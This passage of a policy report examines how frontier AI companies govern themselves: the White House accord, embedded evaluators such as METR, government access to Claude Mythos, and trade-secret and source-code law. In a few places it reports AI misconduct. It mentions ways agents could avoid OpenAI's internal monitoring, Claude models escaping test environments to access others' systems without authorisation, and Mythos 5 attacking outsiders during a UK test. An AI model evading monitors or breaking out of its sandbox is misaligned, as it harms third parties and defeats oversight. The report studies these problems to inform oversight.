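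Outside evaluators can check some of those choices. In May, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic shared non-public material with it, METR issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public text. A government that reads such a review learns much more than the company alone would have told it, but it relies on the company's choice of evaluator and the access the company allowed.

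When companies make joint commitments, governments see the wording and the signatures but trust the companies to do what they promised. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information with each other, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The joint commitment with the most prominent signatories is American.

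### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign. The text takes up one page and the signatures another.

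It opens by making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories then agree to set up four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (how far it pursues the goals its developer intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
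2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

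The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A closing passage acknowledges that it may make sense to turn these steps into law, and commits the companies to them either way.

The phrase "as intended" matters because the intentions are the company's own. If the company in the earlier biological-weapon example intended its filter to stop only the most obvious requests, and the filter does stop them, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so two auditors could pass companies that had checked quite different things.

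The reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to send them to a government or publish them. It also contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The board committee may prove the most useful part, since directors who have received an alarming report can hardly claim ignorance in an American court later.

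### Evaluators with desks and badges

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies follow. He described embedded evaluators as key to verifying any promise to slow down, because they can check training as it happens.

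According to Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026), Anthropic's commitment would give evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their key findings, including what access Anthropic had refused them, without its editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon announced a matching commitment.

The terms the companies sought in negotiations were less generous than those in the essay. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their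 own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full texts and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs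 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team is isolated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, and that Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic has carried out the pledge with one evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was to be the first embedded evaluator, but its arrangement is at an early stage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. This is hard to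 reconcile with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies. As of mid-October, OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedding evaluators.

No law requires any of this, and Anthropic could let the arrangement lapse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation requiring embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and measures to pace the frontier.

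### What the companies would accept from governments

The other developers want quite different laws. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' policy documents, including Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, OpenAI's *Public Policy Agenda*, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* and Zuckerberg's essay *The Future Is for Everyone*.

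| Company | Who would examine the models | Could the government stop a release? | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test frontier models | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one safeguard |
| OpenAI | CAISI, built up into the government's central testing body | Not addressed | Every state law should require them |
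| Google | Developers certify themselves to a new body, FARO | No discretionary power to block | Established audit firms, once a year |
| Meta | The government, using partly trained models and company staff during training | No review before release | Not mentioned |

Industry would fund the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), and the government would supervise it. At first, its auditors would mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process, a weakness it shares with the accord. Zuckerberg rejects review before release on the grounds that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. Yet Meta's plan would give the government partly trained models and engineers to explain them, from which it would learn things that a test of the finished product would miss. He proposes no way for anyone outside the company and the government to see the results.

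Random assignment of assessors deserves more attention because it stops companies from choosing their own. Anthropic recommends that the law require it for everyone, but still picks its own evaluators. Companies' published positions also don't always match what they do in private. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his reading, set a very high bar for the executive branch to block a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he accepted that the company could have handled this better.

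### How private governance has performed

The best test so far concerns Anthropic's August risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR published its review on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but because the models' abilities were limited, much more than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

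A government that read only the public version would therefore have reached roughly the right conclusion for partly the wrong reason. That is dangerous because good monitoring may keep a model's successor safe too, whereas a model that is safe because it isn't very capable gives no assurance about its successor.

A company can give a misleading picture of its safety record without acting in bad faith. Suppose, hypothetically, that its monitors caught 12 of 20 serious incidents. Describing a missed incident in public shows attackers where the monitoring fails, so the company has a legitimate reason to withhold most of the misses. If it publishes all 12 catches and two of the eight misses, its monitors appear to have caught 86 percent of incidents, when the true figure is 60 percent. The bias always runs in the company's favor when the details most worth hiding are also the most alarming. A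 person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies made a similar point to Reuters, saying that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

In a November investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk were redacted. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these included its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, which a government would want to know when planning for the next year.

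Voluntary transparency can also fix problems. OpenAI gave an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, three weeks of deep access to the system it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the work began. METR published the results. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). No regulator required any of this. Several companies have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other people's systems without authorisation.

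The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers a point for each of 100 items they disclose satisfactorily about what went into a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that it had fallen to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The 2025 edition had new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall may come from harder criteria and a different set of companies. The index also measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so a company can earn a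 point for describing a badly designed test.

Employees are the remaining check, since they know what a report leaves out. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated its policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

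Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI holds the investigation's findings. A company needs to enforce confidentiality, especially if it lets people from outside work in its offices. But employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator may well become more careful about what they tell the next evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same week as the dismissals and wrote that companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his argument that rules and laws will not be enough without a change of culture. His criticism should particularly worry readers of system cards, since he knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI produced them.

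### Should companies police themselves?

The case for private governance is that companies know more than governments and can act faster. Anthropic compares itself with a large bank, which understands its own risks better than any outsider can. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei promised to let evaluators in, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, and political institutions struggle to keep up.

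Companies also sometimes restrain themselves to their own disadvantage. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead.

Critics say that the companies' interests will ultimately prevail. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks but draws the opposite conclusion about who should be in charge, because Anthropic is winning the race it wants to pace and is preparing to go public. Ough notes that OpenAI dissolved its "Superalignment" unit within a year of announcing it in 2023, and suggests that embedded evaluators might appeal to companies partly because having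 them keeps legislators away.

The bank comparison helps the critics, as Anthropic half admits when it calls the parallel imperfect. Bank examiners are public officials, and the bank cannot choose them, limit what they tell the regulator or dismiss them. The companies' superior knowledge is a good reason to examine them from the inside, but not to let them select the examiner or edit the findings. Speed is a better argument, and it supports voluntary measures for as long as no law exists. Amodei seems to agree, since he wants governments to require what Anthropic has volunteered.

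### The view from another country

Americans who dislike how a company governs itself can press Congress for a law, refuse to buy its products or sue. Most foreign governments have no vote in Congress, no contract with the developer and no court that can order it to produce documents. The EU is a partial exception, but its powers under the AI Act depend on companies wanting to sell in Europe. China has the least leverage. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, even through third countries, a decision Amodei describes as costly, so Beijing cannot pressure it by threatening to stop buying.

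A foreign government depends almost entirely on what companies publish. Reports under the White House Accord go only as far as company boards, so they give that government no information. METR's right to publish is more useful to it than METR's access. If Anthropic redacts a crucial passage, Congress could try to compel the company to produce it, but a foreign ministry can only read METR's objection.

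A rival state might not believe METR. Its refusal of money from AI companies addresses the worry that it depends on them commercially, but it is still an American organisation whose donors include UK AISI, an agency of an American ally. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that Beijing dismissed the slowdown proposed in Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. Anthropic's campaign for export controls on chips to China gives that charge some support.

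The companies' proposals for new laws would do little to change this. Anthropic's proposal includes areas for coordination with China, among them a treaty modelled on the Cold War arms limitation talks to slow AI systems that improve themselves. Zuckerberg writes only about cooperation between the laboratories and the US government. If Congress adopted OpenAI's plan in full, the company would give its test results to CAISI, and a foreign government would have to ask Washington to see them.

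## Which governments were allowed to test Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the clearest case so far of governments asking to test a foreign model and getting different answers. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, including software used in every country, so foreign governments had good reason to want to test it. The dispute involved four versions.

| Version | Release | UK AISI | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
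|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to chosen partners | Published test results within a week | No access |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to chosen partners | Was testing it by July | Was testing it by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | Did not receive it before release | Did not receive it |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested it before release | Not known |

### April and May: Anthropic chooses

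Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

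The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was also allowed to test Mythos. The following Monday it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. Mythos was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the UK had already taken action based on the findings.

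Other European governments had no similar information to act on. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, which it could not test. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which relays that reporting, attributes the difference mainly to technical competence. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £100 million of public funding and a record of testing at least 16 models. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff but struggled to hire specialists at EU pay rates. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, gave a legal reason, that the Act's binding obligations did not yet apply because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the EU market.

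Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves an unwilling company, since Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to press for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that months of argument over the type and scope of that access followed.

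### June: Washington intervenes

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company had first worked closely for several weeks with its partners, the security industry and the US government. A week after the expansion, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

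On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order restricting the transfer of a technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By its terms, the order also covered UK AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

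The government issued the order because of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, not because of foreign testers. Anthropic answered that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws. It also objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had not followed a transparent process set out in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

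The US government lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, citing a letter that Bloomberg had seen. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, domestic and foreign. Lutnick's letter said that exporting either model no longer required a licence. But according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the letter also recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and future models. After having its main product switched off for 18 days, Anthropic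 will probably ask before sending the next one abroad, even if the law doesn't require it.

### September: the EU gets Mythos 5

UK AISI was running tests on Mythos 5 in July. ENISA was still negotiating.

News reports give different figures for how long the EU waited, mostly because they start counting at different points. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months from April. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the release of Mythos 5 to partners in June. Business Standard counts "more than three months" from the offer in late May, although Clubic dates Anthropic's agreement in principle to June. The end date is clearer. On Thursday 10 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on the record that ENISA had access and was testing the model.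 The handover therefore happened no later than that day, and Clubic also dates it to September. Some stories give 11 September only because they were published a day later.

By then Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, and the Commission said that ENISA would not get it. Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5, while ENISA got access to Mythos 5 after 93 days. If a government takes longer to negotiate access than a developer takes to release a new model, it will always be testing the previous one. This delay matters more when capabilities improve quickly. UK AISI estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

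ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September. The EU's market and laws were the same for both developers, which suggests that the developer's attitude mattered a lot. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had no White House order complicating its talks. The Commission did not say whether political pressure had produced the agreement with Anthropic.

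### Britain loses its place and gets it back

UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 either. Bloomberg first reported this, citing one unnamed person. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee and, according to ITPro, added that no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

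An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American authorities test new models first. The evidence for the request is decent, but it all comes from anonymous sources. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. No one has published the request itself.

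Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior US official saying that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra early, which is consistent with such a policy only if American testers had already finished with both. No one outside the companies and the White House knows whether the request is why Mythos 5.1 stayed in the United States. Anthropic seemed to be complying, and declined to comment. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic's launch announcement said the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access as soon as possible.

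On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story, attributes the news only to the Telegraph, and neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded. The December study by AISI is better evidence. It drew on tests of a pre-release Mythos 5.2, so British testers evidently had early access to Anthropic's best model again. It is unclear whether American officials had to finish their own tests first.

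### Three ways of getting access

What would a country of ten million people, with a good cybersecurity agency but no AI developer of its own, have to do to test the next model like Claude Mythos?

As long as Anthropic chose which governments got access, a country needed to offer something the company valued. Britain offered expertise. A small country could not match UK AISI's budget, but it might specialize in one area, such as testing attacks on power grids, and share the results. That would earn it an invitation, but Anthropic could decline to renew it without giving a reason. The Glasswing expansion added members in more than 15 countries, but it helps governments less than that suggests because the new members are mainly infrastructure operators and software suppliers. A power company with access to Mythos has no duty to report what it learns to its government.

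Once Washington's permission was necessary, expertise was no longer enough to secure access. UK AISI belongs to a close American ally and is, by Bloomberg's account, the best-funded government body of its kind, but it did not get Mythos 5.1. Our country would have to persuade the White House as well as the company, and a US decision made for domestic reasons could end its access in an afternoon, as happened on 12 June. This qualifies the premise that private companies hold the evidence about AI models. Anthropic held Mythos throughout, but from June the US government had a large say in which foreigners could examine it.

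The EU bargained for access, backed by a very large market and an enforceable law. It took 156 days from the first announcement to get access, and the model it got had been superseded. A country of ten million bargaining alone would presumably do worse, so its realistic option is to negotiate through an agency shared with other countries, as the EU's member states did through ENISA. It would then have to accept whatever terms the agency agreed to.

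Access can also be a subject of bargaining. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for its testers. Much of this built on earlier cooperation, and Anthropic did not describe it as given in exchange for lifting the controls. Still, the US government had better access after the dispute than before, while foreign governments waited.

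No report claims that Washington asked London for anything in return in the case of UK AISI, though the timing of the request could suggest similar pressure. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, pitching the institute for a leading role in global AI safety, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The pressure may not need to be explicit, because a government whose standing in AI depends on early access to American models has an incentive to avoid quarrels with the people who can end that access. British officials did play the episode down.

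### Was the restriction justified?

Some restriction was clearly justified. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Until engineers repair such flaws, anyone with the model can more easily attack the people who depend on that software. A foreign agency could find flaws in American systems before Americans had fixed them, and allies spy on each other, so the White House's stated reason for going first is reasonable. It justifies a delay of weeks with a published end date, but it is a much weaker justification for the open-ended wait that the foreign partners had.

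Sceptics reply that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Their main point, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. This counts somewhat against secrecy, but a few weeks without a catastrophe is weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do.

Fear of theft is a second argument for limiting the number of recipients. The US government worried about misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia. But Glasswing partners use Mythos through Anthropic's interface or a cloud service, so they hold no weights that a spy could steal. They could still leak access to the model, and more recipients make a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 recipients, about the size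 of the first group, the chance of at least one leak in a year is roughly 40 percent. With 200, the number after the June expansion, it is 87 percent.

Once Anthropic had decided to share Mythos with some 200 organisations, the risk of leaks was a poor reason to leave out the public bodies responsible for defending whole countries. If each recipient independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking, going from 200 recipients to 201 would raise the chance of at least one leak by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The 1 percent is invented, and a government agency is a more attractive target than most, but ENISA would have to be dozens of times more likely to leak than the average partner to change the result much.

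A better argument concerns accidents. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's attack on outsiders during UK AISI's July test did no real-world harm. But if this can happen to the most experienced government testers, everyone should worry about beginners. The remedy is to require anyone who wants the model to have a secure test environment. A rule based on nationality would treat an American contractor with a badly isolated test network as safer than a careful European agency, when the contractor is more dangerous.

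One argument against restricting access to Mythos is that countries without access still faced the risk. European hospitals and power companies run the operating systems in which Mythos found flaws, and the officials who protect them had to decide what to defend first based on a company's announcement and another government's test results. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's BSI, called it an urgent question whether such tools would reach the open market. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risk.

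Anthropic could fairly answer that Europeans benefited from Mythos without having access to it. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and a repair to a widely used program protects its users everywhere. UK AISI also published its main results. But a European agency could not learn from those results how Mythos would perform against the systems the agency was responsible for, some of which run on software that no Glasswing partner maintains. Time was also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, and ENISA spent the first three of those months negotiating.

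## Secrecy law, trade agreements and security rules that limit disclosure

Even when a developer and its home government agree to share information with another government, laws on secrecy, trade and competition can limit disclosure. Most of these laws predate frontier AI. Trade-secret law gives a company grounds to withhold information and to sue people who leak it. Source-code clauses in trade agreements restrict what a government may ask for. Export controls and classification can stop a company or an official from sharing information with foreigners, even when they want to. Competition law and the prospect of lawsuits mostly make companies cautious about what they tell rivals and regulators.

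### Trade secrets and Article 78

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect such information. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* notes that a trade secret does not have to be registered and keeps its value only while it stays secret.

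Model weights easily qualify as trade secrets, since a rival who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. Much training data comes from the public web, but the developer's choices about what to keep and in what proportions are secret, and would save a competitor many failed experiments. Evaluation sets lose their value once a developer has trained a model on them, because a high score may then only mean that the model remembers the answers.

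Trade-secret law allows a company to disclose its own secrets but restricts employees, contractors and outside evaluators who learned them in confidence. It also gives the company a respectable reason to refuse requests from governments that cannot compel disclosure.

Companies hesitate to share information with an authority partly because it might pass the information to another ministry, lose it to hackers or have to release it under a freedom-of-information law, and nobody can make the information secret again afterwards. A company that hands over material without a promise of confidentiality also weakens its claim to have taken reasonable steps to protect its trade secrets.

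The trade-secret label is easy to abuse, because a company can apply it to almost anything and a regulator can't judge the claim without seeing the material. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secrecy claims among the difficulties of enforcing the EU AI Act. The usual remedy is to make the company hand over the material and require the officials who receive it to keep it confidential, as Article 78 of the Act does.

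According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, everyone involved in applying the EU AI Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. This protection does not apply where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, for instance to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer can therefore argue that a request is too broad, but it cannot refuse one merely because the information is secret.

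Article 78(5) also lets the Commission share confidential information with a non-EU regulatory authority where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, but only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Suppose the EU AI Office finds that a new American model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and Brazil asks for the test results. Without such an arrangement, the Commission could still warn Brazil but could not share the confidential details.

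Paragraph 5 allows the Commission to share confidential information but doesn't require it to, and gives the developer no veto. The duty to delete data binds only the authorities that apply the Act, so a foreign regulator would have to delete its copy only if the confidentiality arrangement required it. The term "regulatory authorities" may be a bigger problem. UK AISI and CAISI test models but are not regulators, so on a strict reading the Commission could not send confidential results to the two foreign bodies best able to understand them. A confidentiality arrangement could name a British or American regulator to receive the results and allow it to share them with the testers for advice.

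### Source-code clauses

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. Irion (2022) explains in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that negotiators began putting binding source-code clauses into trade agreements in 2018. Their stated reason was to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a government makes foreign companies reveal valuable information before they can enter its market. Exporting countries had accused China, among others, of this practice.

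Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, is among the strictest of these clauses. No party may "require the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). The ban covers software owned by people or companies from the other two countries, including algorithms expressed in the code. A regulator or court may still demand code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote preserves the code's status as a trade secret when it is disclosed in this way. The chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a ministry that buys a model can ask for its code in the contract.

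The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, has a narrower ban with fewer exceptions. It took over Article 14.17 from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States abandoned. The clause covers only "mass-market software or products containing such software" and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It has no provision for access by regulators, and mentions court orders only in patent disputes. In Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015), the Software Freedom Law Center called the exclusions "rule-swallowing" and counted disclosure for regulatory compliance among them. But the text lets governments require companies to modify code to comply with the law, which, as Irion notes, is different from letting officials see it.

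The gap is smaller than it looks, because the ban covers only demands that a government makes a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. A court order to produce code in a lawsuit is not such a condition. The clause also protects only companies from member countries, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American, can't rely on it.

The United States had proposed a clause for the WTO's e-commerce agreement that would limit forced disclosure of source code, but it withdrew its support on 25 October 2023, according to *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), a law firm's alert published the next day. (CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* gives the date as 29 October.) The US Trade Representative said it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for domestic debates about data and source code, in a statement quoted by National Chengchi University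 (2023). Business groups objected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023), arguing that forced disclosure of code helps hackers. In March 2026, 67 WTO members signed an e-commerce agreement that ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) calls a much weaker version of the USMCA's digital chapter.

The second Trump administration has returned to such clauses in bilateral agreements. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a survey by a technology industry association, lists ten binding "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade", each of which takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures. The agreement with Indonesia, of 19 February 2026, bars Indonesia from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as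 a condition of doing business, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed agreement on reciprocal trade including digital trade*. It is uncertain whether model weights count as source code, but they are plainly proprietary knowledge. Thomson Reuters' *US-Taiwan reciprocal trade agreement signed* reports that the agreement with Taiwan protects source code, with regulatory exceptions.

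CCIA's survey also describes how the United States could enforce these promises. If the United States believes Indonesia has broken the agreement, it should consult Indonesia "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. The agreement does not prevent new tariffs. An Indonesian regulator who asked to see an American model's weights would have to worry about how the United States would view the request, and would have no neutral panel to appeal to.

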